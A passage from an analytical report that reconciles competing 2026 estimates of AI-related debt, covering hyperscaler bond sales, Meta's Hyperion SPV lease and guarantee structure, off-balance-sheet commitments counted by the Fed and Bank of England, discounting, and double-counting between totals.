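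Alphabet's €6 billion sale followed on November 2. By the next day Goldman had counted three deals worth $41.7 billion, so the third was worth about $10 billion. Two more deals then added $25 billion. In about a week, the five companies sold $67 billion of bonds, which raised their total for the year by 29%, from $229 billion to $296 billion. Alphabet's Canadian bonds brought the total to $300 billion on November 19, not counting the Hong Kong and Singapore sales.

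Morgan Stanley's $466 billion count ends in September, The Economist's article appeared on October 18, and the Federal Reserve stopped collecting information on October 28, one day before Microsoft's sale, so none of their totals should include any of the $67 billion. Adding it to The Economist's $850 billion would give $917 billion, with the same companies and method.

Forecasts have held up just as poorly. In July, Ma reported that the top five hyperscalers were expected to issue $175 billion in all of 2026, when Goldman's count was already at or near $194 billion. Goldman's own July forecast for the year was $250 billion. (凤凰网 prints this as $25 billion, which must be an error.) S&P Global's $400 billion forecast has held up better, partly because it covers more companies. With Nvidia's and SpaceX's June bonds included, the comparable total was about $350 billion by November 20.

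Lynam said the rush occurred because the five companies' combined capital spending had exceeded their operating cash flow in the third quarter, and because some of them were borrowing early for 2027 in case investors became less willing to lend. Early borrowing moves debt into an earlier year's total without changing how much the companies need overall.

Goldman nevertheless raised its forecast for the five companies' bonds in 2027 from about $400 billion in July to $440 billion in November. It expects about $300 billion more in project finance, which a count of the companies' own bonds would not include. The combined $740 billion excludes borrowing by neoclouds, chipmakers and utilities.

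## Leases, guarantees and other commitments outside the debt totals

Counts of the technology giants' own bonds leave out debt that other companies took on because a giant promised to support it. By mid-2026, seven of the giants had signed leases, purchase contracts and guarantees with a face value of more than $3 trillion, about four times the debt on their balance sheets. Central banks and newspapers have tried to total these commitments, but their figures don't measure the same thing as a total of bonds and loans.

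### How Meta supports a data center without borrowing for it

Meta's Hyperion campus in Louisiana, which the Beignet deal pays for, closely follows the pattern that BIS described in March 2026. Meta and its partners set it up in four steps:

1. Meta put the land and the unfinished construction into a joint venture that Blue Owl's funds mostly own, according to The Asset.
2. An SPV called Beignet borrowed more than $27 billion in October 2025. The bond investor PIMCO was a main buyer, and the asset manager BlackRock bought more than $3 billion of the bonds, as Fortune (2025) reported.
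3. Meta agreed to rent every building on the campus once construction was complete. The rent pays the bondholders.
4. Meta guaranteed much of the campus's future value, in case it stops renting.

The debt is easy to confuse with the cost of developing the campus because both are about $27 billion. Bloomberg's *Meta, Blue Owl Confirm JV for Hyperion Data Center* (2025) gives that figure for the development cost. Bloomberg's *Meta, Blue Owl Seal $30 Billion Private Capital Deal for AI* (2025) puts debt and equity together at almost $30 billion. The financing beyond the development cost may cover interest and fees before the rent starts.

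The lease is unusually short. Meta announced an initial term of four years with options to extend, whereas Bisnow, a property news site, puts the usual minimum for a hyperscaler at ten years. Meta wanted the flexibility because it does not know how much computing power it will need in the 2030s. Other technology companies want shorter leases too, and GlobeSt (2026) reports that terms are now often five years instead of the traditional 10 to 15.

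A four-year lease alone would be poor security for bonds that mature in 2049, so Meta made further commitments to the lenders. findvalue23's *Study*, an investor's newsletter post on the deal, sets out the terms. The lease can run for five four-year periods from June 2029. If construction is late, Meta must still pay the full rent and gets credits that it recovers gradually. Meta also pays any costs above 105% of the budget.

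The residual value guarantee covers the first 16 years. If Meta leaves during that time and the campus is worth less than the guaranteed value, Meta pays the venture the difference in cash, up to a cap. Suppose the guaranteed value in 2033 is $20 billion and the campus is worth $12 billion. If Meta left then, it would owe $8 billion.

For the lenders, the lease and the guarantee together are nearly as good as a 20-year lease. If Meta stays for all five periods, its rent runs until 2049, when the bonds mature. If it leaves earlier, the guarantee should replace much of the lost rent. The only obvious gap is at the very end, and it closes if the guarantee covers a departure after exactly 16 years. S&P rated the bonds A+, according to Arpu's *Why Is Meta Selling Its AI Factories Before They're Even Built?*, and they yielded 6.58%, which is high for that rating.

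### Why none of it was on Meta's balance sheet

Different accounting rules apply to the bonds, the lease and the guarantee. The bonds are the SPV's debt, and Meta would have to include them in its accounts only if it controlled the SPV. Control depends on who makes the important decisions and who bears the losses, as well as who owns the most shares. Whether Meta has control is debatable, because it manages the construction and the property and has taken on much of the risk.

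Under US rules, a company records a lease only when the lease begins, which for Hyperion is 2029. It then records the rent for the years it is reasonably certain to stay, which for Meta could be as few as four. This accounting seems a likelier reason for the short lease periods than the one findvalue23 gives, which is to stop rating agencies from treating the lease as debt, because the agencies can make their own adjustments.

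The short lease term greatly reduces the reported commitment. Repaying $27 billion over 20 years at 6.58% takes about $2.5 billion a year. If the rent covered only those payments, Meta would owe about $10 billion for the first four years, compared with $49 billion for all 20. The actual rent is probably higher, because the owners want a profit and interest builds up before 2029.

Meta would have to record the guarantee if it expected to pay. It describes such payments as "not probable" in its filing, according to *How to Read an AI Headline*, a newsletter that examined the seven companies' accounts (Cape Fear Advisors, 2026). The newsletter puts the cap on Meta's guarantees at $28 billion. Most or all of that is presumably for Hyperion, so the most Meta could owe under the guarantee is about as much as the SPV borrowed.

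Companies with strong credit can also guarantee what other companies owe. In August 2026 Nvidia agreed to cover up to $105 billion at a campus that the developer SB Energy is building in Ohio, where OpenAI will be a tenant. Nvidia pays if a tenant becomes insolvent or fails to pay its rent. The guarantee takes effect as the leases begin, and its cap declines over 20 years. Chip designers often guarantee the resale value of chips that smaller companies pledge as collateral, according to 樊's summary of the Federal Reserve's report. Some chip designers also own shares in these customers, so one customer's failure could cost them an investment, a guarantee payment and future sales.

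### The Federal Reserve's more than $3 trillion

The Federal Reserve counted more than $1 trillion of leases that had not yet begun and more than $2 trillion of guarantees and contract commitments at the seven technology companies whose debt it also tracks. The contracts are mostly take-or-pay, so the buyer owes the money whether or not it takes the goods. Lichtenberg reports that Michael Barr described the total as the "potential maximum nominal value" of the obligations.

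Cape Fear Advisors rebuilt the total from the companies' filings nearest to June 30, the last date on the Fed's chart.

| Commitment | Amount | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Purchase and supply contracts | $1.93 trillion | 61% |
| Leases not yet begun | $1.14 trillion | 36% |
| Guarantees for other companies, at their caps | $115 billion | 4% |
| Total | about $3.18 trillion | |

The Fed's chart shows about $3.07 trillion by the newsletter's reading, and the newsletter's own total is within 4% of that. The Fed does not explain exactly which contracts it counted, so the rebuilt figures are the best available guide.

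The guarantees attract much of the worry but are a small part of the total. Adding the $105 billion that Nvidia signed seven weeks after the chart's last date would bring them to only about 7%. Alphabet alone accounts for $707 billion of the purchase contracts, but its contracts cover energy and content as well as equipment, so some of that money will probably pay for videos rather than data centers.

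The Fed's total also leaves out many commitments. For example, it excludes the rent OpenAI owes at the Ohio campus and whatever SB Energy has promised its builders there, because neither company is among the seven it covers.

Other counts broadly support the Fed's lease figure. Reuters' *AI data-centre race builds $1 trillion lease burden for Big Tech* (2026) found $1.09 trillion of leases that had not yet begun at Alphabet, Amazon, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle, nearly four times the roughly $285 billion of lease liabilities already recorded. Fortune (2026) reported in February that Moody's had found $662 billion at the same five companies at the end of 2025, so the total grew by about 65% in roughly half a year. Morgan Stanley counted $1.1 trillion of these leases and $1.7 trillion of purchase commitments at the seven companies the Fed covered, according to Axios' *Why Big Tech's AI spending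 is bigger than you think* (2026).

### Nikkei's $1.65 trillion

The Japanese newspaper Nikkei reached a much lower total in July, in *Five US tech giants' hidden debts soar to $1.65tn on opaque AI funding*. The total covers the same five companies as Reuters' count and includes long-term orders for chips and servers as well as leases, though some of the data are estimates. Fortune (2026) noted that Nikkei's total was eight times what it had been four years earlier.

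Nikkei left out Nvidia and Broadcom, and it published before four of the five companies had reported their second-quarter results, so most of its data probably end in March. These differences may not explain the whole gap, because by midyear the five companies' leases and Alphabet's purchase contracts alone came to about $1.8 trillion. Either commitments grew very quickly in the spring or Nikkei counted fewer kinds of contract than the Fed.

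Nikkei's figure of about $1.35 trillion for the debt on the five companies' balance sheets is not comparable with any of the debt totals. The Fed expected the debt of its seven companies, which include all five, to pass only $800 billion by the end of 2026. Adding the $285 billion of recorded leases would still leave a gap of more than $250 billion, so Nikkei was probably counting other liabilities as well, such as unpaid bills. The Wire, an Indian news site, concluded from Nikkei's figures that the five companies "owe more money off the books than they do on them". That may be true of all their obligations, rather than debt alone.

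### The Bank of England's $4 trillion

The Bank of England's estimate of just over $4 trillion is the largest, but it includes debt that the six companies it covers have already recorded. EconoTimes' *Bank of England Estimates Potential Hyperscaler Exposure* (2026) lists the other parts as leases, purchase commitments, guarantees and backup facilities. Faisal's *Bank of England Warns AI's $4 Trillion Financing Web Could Spread Stress* (2026) lists the companies as Alphabet, Amazon, Meta, Microsoft, Oracle and SpaceX, and reports that the Bank does not present the figure as a loss.

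The Bank's estimate is close to the Fed's once recorded debt is removed. The six companies probably owe about $800 billion, which leaves about $3.2 trillion of commitments. The match is partly luck, because the lists of companies differ and the Bank's figures may be more recent. But commitments did not grow by $1 trillion in two weeks, as the two headlines might suggest.

In its *Financial Stability Report* (2026), published on November 26, the Bank was more concerned with how AI financing connects companies than with its size. It called the financing "increasingly complex, circular and opaque" and warned that these connections make stress in one part of the financial system more likely to spread to another.

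| Who counted | Companies | What the estimate includes | Date of the data | Amount |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Moody's | Alphabet, Amazon, Meta, Microsoft, Oracle | leases not yet begun | end of 2025 | $662 billion |
| Reuters | the same five | leases not yet begun | around mid-2026 | $1.09 trillion |
| Nikkei | the same five | leases and purchase contracts | probably March 2026 for most | $1.65 trillion |
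| Morgan Stanley | the five, Broadcom and Nvidia | leases and purchase contracts | published by August 2026 | $2.8 trillion |
| Federal Reserve | the same seven | leases, contracts and guarantees | June 2026 | more than $3 trillion |
| Bank of England | the five and SpaceX | leases, contracts, guarantees, backup facilities and recorded debt | published in November 2026 | just over $4 trillion |

### What discounting does to the totals

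These estimates generally add up all future payments at face value, even those due in the 2040s. A dollar due in 15 years is worth much less than a dollar today, because a company could cover it by setting aside a smaller sum now and letting it earn interest. Discounting converts future payments into their value today.

Suppose a company owes $100 billion of rent in equal payments over 15 years, or $6.67 billion at the end of each year. At an interest rate of 6%, the value today is:

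$6.67 billion × (1 − 1.06⁻¹⁵) ÷ 0.06 = $6.67 billion × 9.71 ≈ $65 billion

A company that borrowed $65 billion at 6% could repay it with the same $100 billion of payments. A debt total would include only the $65 billion borrowed, not the future interest, while a total of commitments would include the full $100 billion. Adding the two totals therefore mixes amounts that exclude interest with amounts that effectively include it.

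The result depends heavily on when the payments fall due.

| How the company pays $100 billion | Value today at 6% |
|---|---|
| Evenly over 15 years | $65 billion |
| Evenly over 15 years, starting three years later | $54 billion |
| Evenly over 5 years | $84 billion |
| Evenly over 3 years | $89 billion |

The second row most closely resembles a long lease on an unfinished data center. Using Hyperion's yield of 6.58% instead of 6% would lower the $65 billion only to about $62 billion.

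Discounting reduces the Fed's total by a smaller percentage than it reduces the leases within it. If the $1.14 trillion of leases that Cape Fear Advisors found all ran for 15 years, they would be worth $620 billion to $740 billion today, and shorter leases would be worth more. Contracts for chips and other equipment probably last only a few years, and if the other $2.04 trillion fell due evenly over three years, it would be worth about $1.8 trillion today. On those assumptions, discounting lowers the total from about $3.2 trillion to between $2.4 trillion and $2.6 trillion.

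### What an analyst would count twice

Overlap between the totals is a more serious problem than discounting. In Hyperion's case, AllMind, a financial data site, describes the bonds as Rule 144A securities, the kind that the Fed includes in its $1.1 trillion of outstanding public debt. The rent belongs in the Fed's figure for leases that have not begun, and the guarantee belongs in its figure for guarantees and contracts. An analyst who added the Fed's totals would therefore count about $65 billion for a campus that costs $27 billion: $27 billion of bonds, a rough estimate of $10 billion in rent, and $28 billion of guarantees.

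Meta could conceivably pay rent for four years, leave, and then owe a guarantee payment to make up the campus's lost value. Meta's figure for its maximum exposure includes both the rent and the guarantee. But both repay the same bonds, so adding them to the bonds would count the same debt twice.

The same problem affects much of the borrowing by SPVs that lease to technology companies, which makes up most of The Economist's $79 billion for data center SPVs in 2026. If the Fed's debt count missed an SPV's debt because it was privately placed, the lease might be the only public sign of that debt, and including the lease would fill a gap instead of counting the debt twice. Outsiders often can't tell whether the Fed's count includes a particular SPV's debt.

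Purchase contracts can also overlap. Suppose Microsoft orders $10 billion of chips from Nvidia, which then orders $3 billion of parts to make them. Both companies are among the Fed's seven, so the total includes $13 billion of commitments, even though Microsoft's payment will cover Nvidia's parts bill. Cape Fear counted $279 billion of supply and capacity commitments at Nvidia, many of them presumably made because of orders from other companies on the list.

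Commitments and debts can also overlap over time. If Microsoft sells a $10 billion bond next year to pay for those chips, a debt replaces the commitment. Adding this year's commitments to next year's bonds would then count the same purchase twice.

Companies may never have to pay some of this money. A tenant can usually cancel the lease if the landlord does not deliver the building, and most guarantees require payment only if another company fails. Reuters warns that companies could otherwise find it difficult to get rid of data centers they no longer need.

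### Debts in all but name, or ordinary contracts

The BIS economists call SPV arrangements like Hyperion "economically akin to debt". A hyperscaler could sell bonds and build the data center itself, or it could let an SPV sell the bonds and then pay rent. Either way, investors lend because they trust the hyperscaler to keep paying, and it owes fixed payments for years. *Building AI on credit* (Eren, 2026), a BIS paper from October, found that long-term debt and complex off-balance-sheet arrangements were funding a rising share of AI investment.

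BIS also noted that an SPV may have to refinance when private lenders no longer want to finance data centers, or that a guarantee may force a hyperscaler to pay when its own business is weak. Banks could also be affected because they provide credit lines to the SPVs. The Fed similarly concluded that large technology companies may have to absorb losses "substantially larger than suggested by their on-balance-sheet liabilities".

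The opposing view is that most companies sign contracts like these, which are not usually called debt. Axios compares them to a family's agreement to rent a vacation house for the next five summers. A bank deciding whether to lend to the family would not treat that agreement like a mortgage, because the family has not received anything yet and will get a vacation for its money. Similarly, a company that has ordered electricity for 2030 will receive electricity it can use to earn revenue. The commitments are also legal and appear in the notes to the companies' accounts, and many will move onto the balance sheet when the leases begin.

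The comparison works well for electricity, fairly well for chips and badly for Hyperion. To match Hyperion, the owner would have to be building the vacation house with borrowed money. The family would have to pay rent even if the house wasn't finished on time, cover much of any cost overrun and compensate the owner if the house lost value after they stopped renting it, all of which a careful bank would want to know about.

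The Fed's $3 trillion mixes two kinds of obligation. More than half is purchase contracts, which are mostly ordinary business costs, though a company that ordered too much would still have to pay. The leases and guarantees are closer to debt. If the leases all run for 15 years, their present value is $620 billion to $740 billion, close to the $800 billion of debt that the seven companies were expected to record by the end of 2026. That is a large additional claim on the companies' cash, which matters to their creditors. But adding the leases to a total of all AI debt would count much of the same money twice, because SPVs and developers have already borrowed it.

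## Why the totals differ and how far they can be reconciled

Without chipmakers, equipment suppliers and power companies, The Economist's $850 billion falls to about $465 billion, almost exactly Morgan Stanley's $466 billion. The match is a coincidence, because the two counts differ by about $50 billion on six of the best-known borrowers and by about the same amount in the opposite direction on everyone else.

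### The counts side by side

Credit analysts now separate AI debt from other debt across markets, according to The Information's *AI Data Center Debt Is Showing Up Everywhere*, but they do not all define AI debt the same way. In the table below, "undisclosed" means that published accounts do not give the definition, and "apparently" and "probably" mark inferences from examples or arithmetic.

| Count | Borrowers | Instruments | Purpose | Dates | Geography | New or outstanding |
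|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Morgan Stanley, $466 billion | hyperscalers, neoclouds, developers, SoftBank; full list undisclosed | bonds, some loans, asset-backed debt, probably some private credit | undisclosed | January to September 2026 | worldwide | new |
| The Economist, about $850 billion | hyperscalers, neoclouds, SPVs, SoftBank, chipmakers, equipment suppliers, power companies | undisclosed, apparently all debt | apparently any | January to about mid-October 2026 | US for power companies, otherwise undisclosed | new |
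| The Economist, more than $3 trillion | the same | all balance-sheet debt | any | October 2026 | the same | outstanding |
| Federal Reserve, more than $680 billion | mostly investment-grade technology companies; full list undisclosed | public deals and Rule 144A securities | "advanced computing", rule undisclosed | 2026, to October | undisclosed | new |
| Federal Reserve, more than $1.1 trillion | undisclosed | public debt | the same | October 2026 | undisclosed | outstanding |
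| Bloomberg, nearly $368 billion | hyperscalers and data center developers | bonds, apparently including junk | apparently any | January to late October 2026 | worldwide | new |
| Goldman Sachs, $296 billion | core four and Oracle | bonds | any | January to about November 5, 2026 | apparently all currencies | new |
| S&P Global, $225 billion | hyperscalers and related companies such as Nvidia | bonds | apparently any | January to mid-2026 | undisclosed | new |
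| Unattributed, $599 billion | undisclosed | bonds, leveraged loans, private debt | undisclosed | January to late November 2026 | worldwide | new |

The counts are least clear about what the borrowing is for. Only the Federal Reserve specifies a purpose, and the accounts of its report do not explain how it treats a bond that pays for both data centers and share buybacks.

Morgan Stanley's "worldwide" total may also leave out Chinese borrowing. The newsletter *Weekly Debt Capital Markets Digest*, citing Bloomberg, reported that Chinese technology companies raised $38 billion of debt in 2026. No report on Morgan Stanley's total names a Chinese borrower. If the bank left out all $38 billion, and all of it was for AI, the worldwide total would be about 8% higher. The actual omission is probably smaller, since Chinese technology companies also borrow for other reasons.

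### From $850 billion to $466 billion

| Step | Change | Running total |
|---|---|---|
| The Economist's total | | $850 billion |
| Remove equipment suppliers and power companies | −$301 billion | $549 billion |
| Remove chipmakers and their suppliers | −$84 billion | $465 billion |
| Use Morgan Stanley's figure for six hyperscalers | −$50 billion | $415 billion |
| Add what Morgan Stanley finds at other borrowers | +$51 billion | $466 billion |

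The two totals nearly match once the chipmakers are removed, but their components still differ. The $465 billion consists of $304 billion for the core four, Oracle and SpaceX, plus $161 billion for SPVs, listed neoclouds and SoftBank. Morgan Stanley counts $254 billion for the same six companies and $212 billion for everyone else. The $51 billion in the last row is the amount needed to make the sum work, and no source reports it.

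It is uncertain even which source has the higher figure for borrowers outside the six, because Morgan Stanley may or may not count chipmakers' ordinary bonds. If it counts all $84 billion of the chipmakers' borrowing, its total should be compared with The Economist's $549 billion, which includes $245 billion for borrowers outside the six. Morgan Stanley has $212 billion for that group. Its figures would then be lower for both groups, and the two totals would no longer nearly match.

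If the bank leaves chipmakers out, its total must include about $51 billion that The Economist's parts lack. That is plausible. The Economist's neocloud figure covers only listed companies, so it should exclude Nscale, a neocloud still waiting to go public in October. *Adding It Up* (Cape Fear Advisors, 2026) reports that Nscale had raised $3.36 billion in convertible notes. Some of Morgan Stanley's $22 billion of asset-backed debt may also fall outside The Economist's SPV figure.

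Smaller deals also add up. One edition of debtserious's weekly digest includes a $926 million loan to the neocloud Lambda, $441 million of debt for the young company Global AI, and $2.25 billion of bonds from the data center developer ZenithArc. Together they come to $3.6 billion, whereas $51 billion spread over nine months averages only about $1.3 billion a week. Morgan Stanley led the Lambda loan, so its strategists almost certainly knew about it. ZenithArc's bonds pay for a building that the trading firm Jane Street will rent, so an analyst could reasonably count them as AI debt or exclude them.

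### The $50 billion gap at six companies

The gap at the hyperscalers is easier to examine because other counts cover the same companies. Morgan Stanley's figures, as 高 reports them, imply about $204 billion for the core four. This assumes that the core four's $132 billion of bonds were all in dollars and that they also sold all $72 billion of the hyperscalers' foreign bonds. Goldman counts $229 billion for the core four and Oracle, which also leaves $204 billion after subtracting Oracle's $25 billion.

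| Borrower | The Economist | Morgan Stanley, estimated | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Core four | $214 billion | $204 billion | $10 billion |
| Oracle | $25 billion | $25 billion | none |
| SpaceX | $65 billion | $25 billion | $40 billion |
| Total | $304 billion | $254 billion | $50 billion |

So SpaceX accounts for about four-fifths of the gap.

The Economist's later cut-off explains almost none of the difference, because the core four and Oracle sold hardly any debt between the end of September and October 28.

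The extra weeks could matter a little more for other borrowers. If the $599 billion estimate continues Morgan Stanley's series, AI-related issuance in all of October was about $53 billion. Microsoft sold $25 billion of that at the very end of the month, so at most $28 billion could have come before The Economist's article, and the actual amount was probably much less.

Bank loans could plausibly explain the $10 billion (5%) difference between the totals for the core four. Morgan Stanley counts some loans to weaker companies, but there is no sign that it counts ordinary bank loans to Amazon or Meta. Short-term notes or exchange rates could also account for a difference of this size.

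The totals for SpaceX are harder to reconcile. One possible explanation is a bridge loan, which a company takes out for a short time until it can sell bonds or shares. For example, *What Closed, and What Is Still Waiting* (Cape Fear Advisors, 2026) reports that the data center company Core Scientific had drawn $925 million of a one-year bridge loan. If Core Scientific repaid the loan by selling bonds, a count of issuance would include the same $925 million twice.

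The same thing may have happened at SpaceX, but it cannot easily explain the whole difference. SpaceX sold $25 billion of bonds in June, which could have repaid at most $25 billion of bridge loans. Counting both would give $50 billion, $15 billion short of The Economist's $65 billion. SpaceX might have repaid a larger loan partly with other money, such as the proceeds of a share sale. The Economist does not split its figure into loans and bonds, so an outsider cannot check.

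Another possible explanation is that the $65 billion includes a deal that had not closed. SpaceX was negotiating roughly $40 billion of financing for Nvidia chips, led by Apollo, and adding that to the $25 billion gives $65 billion. But Cape Fear Advisors found the deal still unsigned on October 11, and it had not closed by late October, whereas The Economist describes the $65 billion as debt that SpaceX had already issued. A reporter adding up announced deals might still have included the Apollo financing. The match could also be a coincidence, as with $465 billion and $466 billion.

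If The Economist did include the Apollo deal, it arguably attributed the debt to the wrong company, since the borrower is a separate entity that leases the chips to SpaceX. By December the deal had closed, and Cape Fear Advisors gave the value of the lease as up to $51.3 billion. This transaction could therefore add nothing, $40 billion or $51.3 billion to a total, depending on the rules and cut-off date used.

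Loans that borrowers draw in stages cause similar but smaller differences between totals. CoreWeave arranged two such loans in 2026, for $8.5 billion and $2.6 billion, and a total could include the full $11.1 billion or only what CoreWeave has drawn.

### Where the Federal Reserve's $680 billion fits

The Fed's total lies between the other two in size, but the larger counts don't contain the smaller ones. EconoTimes warns against treating the Fed's total and the $599 billion estimate as nested, and the same warning applies to The Economist's count.

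A few individual debts show why.

| Debt | Morgan Stanley | The Economist | Federal Reserve |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alphabet's dollar bonds | yes | yes | yes |
| Nvidia's $25 billion of bonds | unclear | yes | probably |
| A US utility's bonds | apparently not | yes, if the utility is on its list | apparently not |
| Nscale's convertible notes | unclear | apparently not | yes, if sold under Rule 144A |
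| SPV notes sold to insurers under Section 4(a)(2) | possibly | probably | no |

Neither total is a subset of the other. The Fed's total is $214 billion higher than Morgan Stanley's. Borrowing in October could explain up to $28 billion of the difference. Chipmakers' borrowing could explain up to $84 billion more, if the Fed counts all of it and Morgan Stanley counts none. That leaves at least $102 billion unexplained. The true gap in coverage is probably larger, because the Fed leaves out private placements and probably many of the loans that Morgan Stanley includes, and each billion dollars it leaves out adds a billion to the unexplained amount.

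The amounts The Economist gives for individual borrowers add up to $549 billion, which is $131 billion less than the Fed's total. So even if the Fed counted every dollar these companies borrowed, it must also have counted at least $131 billion borrowed by others. The Fed's data run ten days later, but the largest bond issuers issued almost no bonds in those days.

That money is about as much as the $90 billion to $160 billion of The Economist's total that utility bonds and equipment suppliers could not account for. Both amounts could largely be debt of data center developers and landlords, which The Economist does not mention by name and the Fed would naturally count. This is a guess, since neither publishes a breakdown that could confirm it, and utilities' loans could also account for the unexplained part of The Economist's total.

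The totals overlap heavily, although they are not nested. The three headline figures for new borrowing add up to almost $2 trillion, but the $229 billion of bonds from the core four and Oracle is probably in all three, or nearly so. If so, counting it three times overstates borrowing by about $458 billion. Most of the Fed's $680 billion is also included in its $1.1 trillion total for outstanding debt.

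Private placements under Section 4(a)(2) are an exception, because the Fed excludes them by rule and an analyst could add them to its $680 billion without double-counting. But nobody publishes a total for them.

### Why one boom has several growth rates

Morgan Stanley's count rose about 4.6-fold in a year. The Economist and the Fed found similar growth, about fourfold and fivefold respectively, but over three years, from 2023 to 2026.

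| Count | Earlier figure | Later figure | Growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Morgan Stanley | $101 billion, January to September 2025 | $466 billion, January to September 2026 | 4.6 times |
| Morgan Stanley | $216 billion, all of 2025 | $466 billion, January to September 2026 | 2.2 times |
| Morgan Stanley's June forecast | $216 billion, all of 2025 | $570 billion, all of 2026 | 2.6 times |
| Bloomberg | about $60 billion or less, to late October 2025 | $368 billion, to late October 2026 | more than 6 times |
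| The Economist | a little over $210 billion, 2023 | $850 billion, to mid-October 2026 | about 4 times |
| Federal Reserve | $130 billion, all of 2023 | $680 billion, 2026 to October | about 5 times |

Morgan Stanley's figures show borrowing growing by a factor of 2.2 to 4.6, depending on which part of 2025 is the baseline. One headline can say borrowing "more than doubled" and another that it "more than quadrupled", and both can be citing the bank correctly.

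Compared by monthly pace, because 2026 is incomplete, The Economist's total rose about fivefold from 2023 and the Fed's rose six- to sevenfold. That is average annual growth of about 75% for The Economist and 90% to 95% for the Fed. Morgan Stanley's 4.6-fold rise is a 360% increase in a single year.

These rates can all be right because borrowing grew unevenly. The Fed's total for 2023 and Morgan Stanley's total for the first nine months of 2025 both work out at about $11 billion a month. But the Fed counts more debt, roughly 1.4 times as much as Morgan Stanley in 2026. If that ratio also held in 2025, borrowing on the Fed's definition rose from $11 billion a month in 2023 to about $16 billion a month in early and mid-2025, then to more than $70 billion a month a year later. Nearly all of the increase since 2023 therefore came after the summer of 2025. The assumption is rough, but this conclusion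 would change only if the Fed's definition had covered far more debt than Morgan Stanley's in 2025.

Measured growth depends as much on scope as on the base year. It is faster in totals that focus more closely on the companies that changed their borrowing habits. The Economist's total, which includes utilities, rose fourfold; without them, the rise would probably be more than sixfold. At the other extreme, Morgan Stanley found a roughly 25-fold rise in the core four's investment-grade bond sales.

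Bloomberg's figures, which 董 reports, are fairly narrow in scope and pass a simple check. Bond sales by governments, banks and companies reached $6.61 trillion by late October, up 15%, or about $860 billion, from a year earlier. Sales by hyperscalers and data center developers rose by a little over $300 billion, which is 36% of the total increase and close to Bloomberg's "about a third".

Measuring AI borrowing as a share of the whole market avoids some of these problems because it accounts for growth in other borrowing. In The Straits Times' *AI borrowing binge rattles US markets* (2026), Chris Della Fave of the advisory firm Post Oak Group put AI at 25% of corporate bond issuance, up from 4% two years earlier. By the Fed's measure, AI's share for nonfinancial investment-grade companies rose from less than 6% in 2023 to about 31%. The two shares rose by similar amounts despite their different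 definitions, so the change in the market's make-up is more certain than any single growth rate.

### Figures that changed in retelling

The Straits Times article is a report by the news agency AFP, and its web page gives three different periods for the borrowing total. The article says technology companies borrowed around $500 billion "in the nine months since January". The page's search-engine description says nearly $500 billion "in 2024", and an AI-generated summary above the text says around $500 billion "since 2024".

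Only the article's version of the $500 billion figure is believable. The article describes borrowing in 2024 as "next to nothing", so companies can't have borrowed $500 billion that year. The figure can't be the total since 2024 either, because Morgan Stanley's totals for 2025 and the first nine months of 2026 already add up to $682 billion. The description and the summary also say technology giants borrowed the money, and the summary names Google, Meta, Amazon and Microsoft, but those four borrowed less than half of it. AFP does not name a source for the figure, but the period and the size suggest that it rounded up Morgan Stanley's $466 billion.

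The AFP article gives Oracle's debt as $125 billion, while The Economist gave $169 billion less than two weeks later. Oracle did not borrow $44 billion in between, so one figure probably includes leases or loans that the other omits. AFP also writes that Goldman expects a "ramp-up" to $1.2 trillion in 2027. That figure is probably Goldman's forecast of the companies' spending, although the article reads as if it meant borrowing. Goldman expected debt to pay for 35% of the technology giants' AI investment, and 35% of $1.2 trillion is $420 billion, close to its forecast at the time of about $400 billion in bonds from the five largest companies.

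EconoTimes also caused confusion by combining separate figures into ranges. It put 2026 bond sales by the core four and Oracle at "$228 billion to $296 billion". The two ends almost exactly match Goldman's counts on October 28 and about a week later, so the $68 billion gap reflects the bonds the companies rushed to sell in between rather than doubt about the amount.

The same article gives $570 billion to $680 billion for broader measures that include high-yield bonds. The $680 billion is the Fed's count to October. The $570 billion looks like Morgan Stanley's June forecast for the whole of 2026, which Ajmera reported as "nearly $570 billion". If so, the range combines an old forecast with a count of actual borrowing.

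EconoTimes also describes $368 billion as investment-grade AI bonds. Bloomberg had published nearly the same amount a month earlier for hyperscalers and data center developers. On the same day, InternetUA cited a Bloomberg figure of more than $313 billion for what sounds like the same group of borrowers. Bloomberg's overall bond data include junk, so the most likely explanation is that the $313 billion covers investment-grade bonds and the $368 billion adds junk, though Bloomberg may have used different lists of companies.

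The label affects an earlier check on the Fed's total. According to 樊, investment-grade technology companies issued most of the Fed's $680 billion. The $368 billion would be 54% of that total, but $313 billion is only 46%. Adding $25 billion of bonds from Nvidia, which is neither a hyperscaler nor a developer, raises the share to about half. The Fed's statement can still be right, but any majority would be smaller than the 54% calculated from $368 billion.

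### Tracing the $599 billion

EconoTimes published the unattributed $599 billion estimate on November 28. 金融界 ran it the next day, crediting the Chinese news site Guandian (观点网), which said only that it had compiled the item from public information. Guandian's item is dated November 29, so it is unlikely to be the original source. EconoTimes and Guandian probably both drew on an earlier report.

The number itself points to Morgan Stanley. None of the other well-known counts could produce it:

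- Bloomberg had only $368 billion in late October.
- The Fed had already passed $680 billion by then.
- The Economist had reached about $850 billion in mid-October.

The monthly figures are also consistent. The estimate includes $80 billion for November, which makes it the second-highest month, behind June. In Morgan Stanley's series, July and August together came to about $94 billion, and August must have exceeded September's $23 billion, so July was below $71 billion and therefore below November. The large technology companies' known bond sales in November total $36 billion to $46 billion, depending on when one deal took place, so $80 billion for all AI borrowers is plausible.

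The slightly higher figures for 2025 and June 2026 look like revisions, so the bank is probably the source of the $599 billion. Anyone quoting that total should still call it unattributed. Subtracting the bank's older totals from it would mix new borrowing in October and November with corrections to earlier months.

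## What the totals show about strain in credit markets

The totals for AI borrowing include only deals that found lenders, so a record total shows that a great many lenders agreed to lend. In October 2026, investors and reporters often cited the size of the borrowing as evidence of the opposite, that lenders were reaching their limit. Failed deals would be better evidence of that, but the totals leave them out. Blue Owl, for example, once failed to raise outside money for a $4 billion CoreWeave data center, as 李 recounts in *不予兜底！高盛、摩根大通拒绝承销11%高息AI芯片贷，AI融资风险谁来接？*.

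A month of low borrowing is just as ambiguous, because borrowers may have chosen to wait or lenders may have turned them down. Bond prices help distinguish the two. A bond's yield is the annual return to someone who buys it at today's price and holds it until it matures. Its spread is the difference between that yield and the yield on US government bonds (Treasuries) of similar maturity, usually given in basis points (hundredths of a percentage point).

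| | Spreads narrow | Spreads widen |
|---|---|---|
| **Borrowing rises** | lenders have become keener | borrowers want more than lenders will readily supply |
| **Borrowing falls** | borrowers are probably waiting | lenders are probably pulling back |

This is only a rough guide, since spreads can also widen because investors expect a flood of bonds next month.

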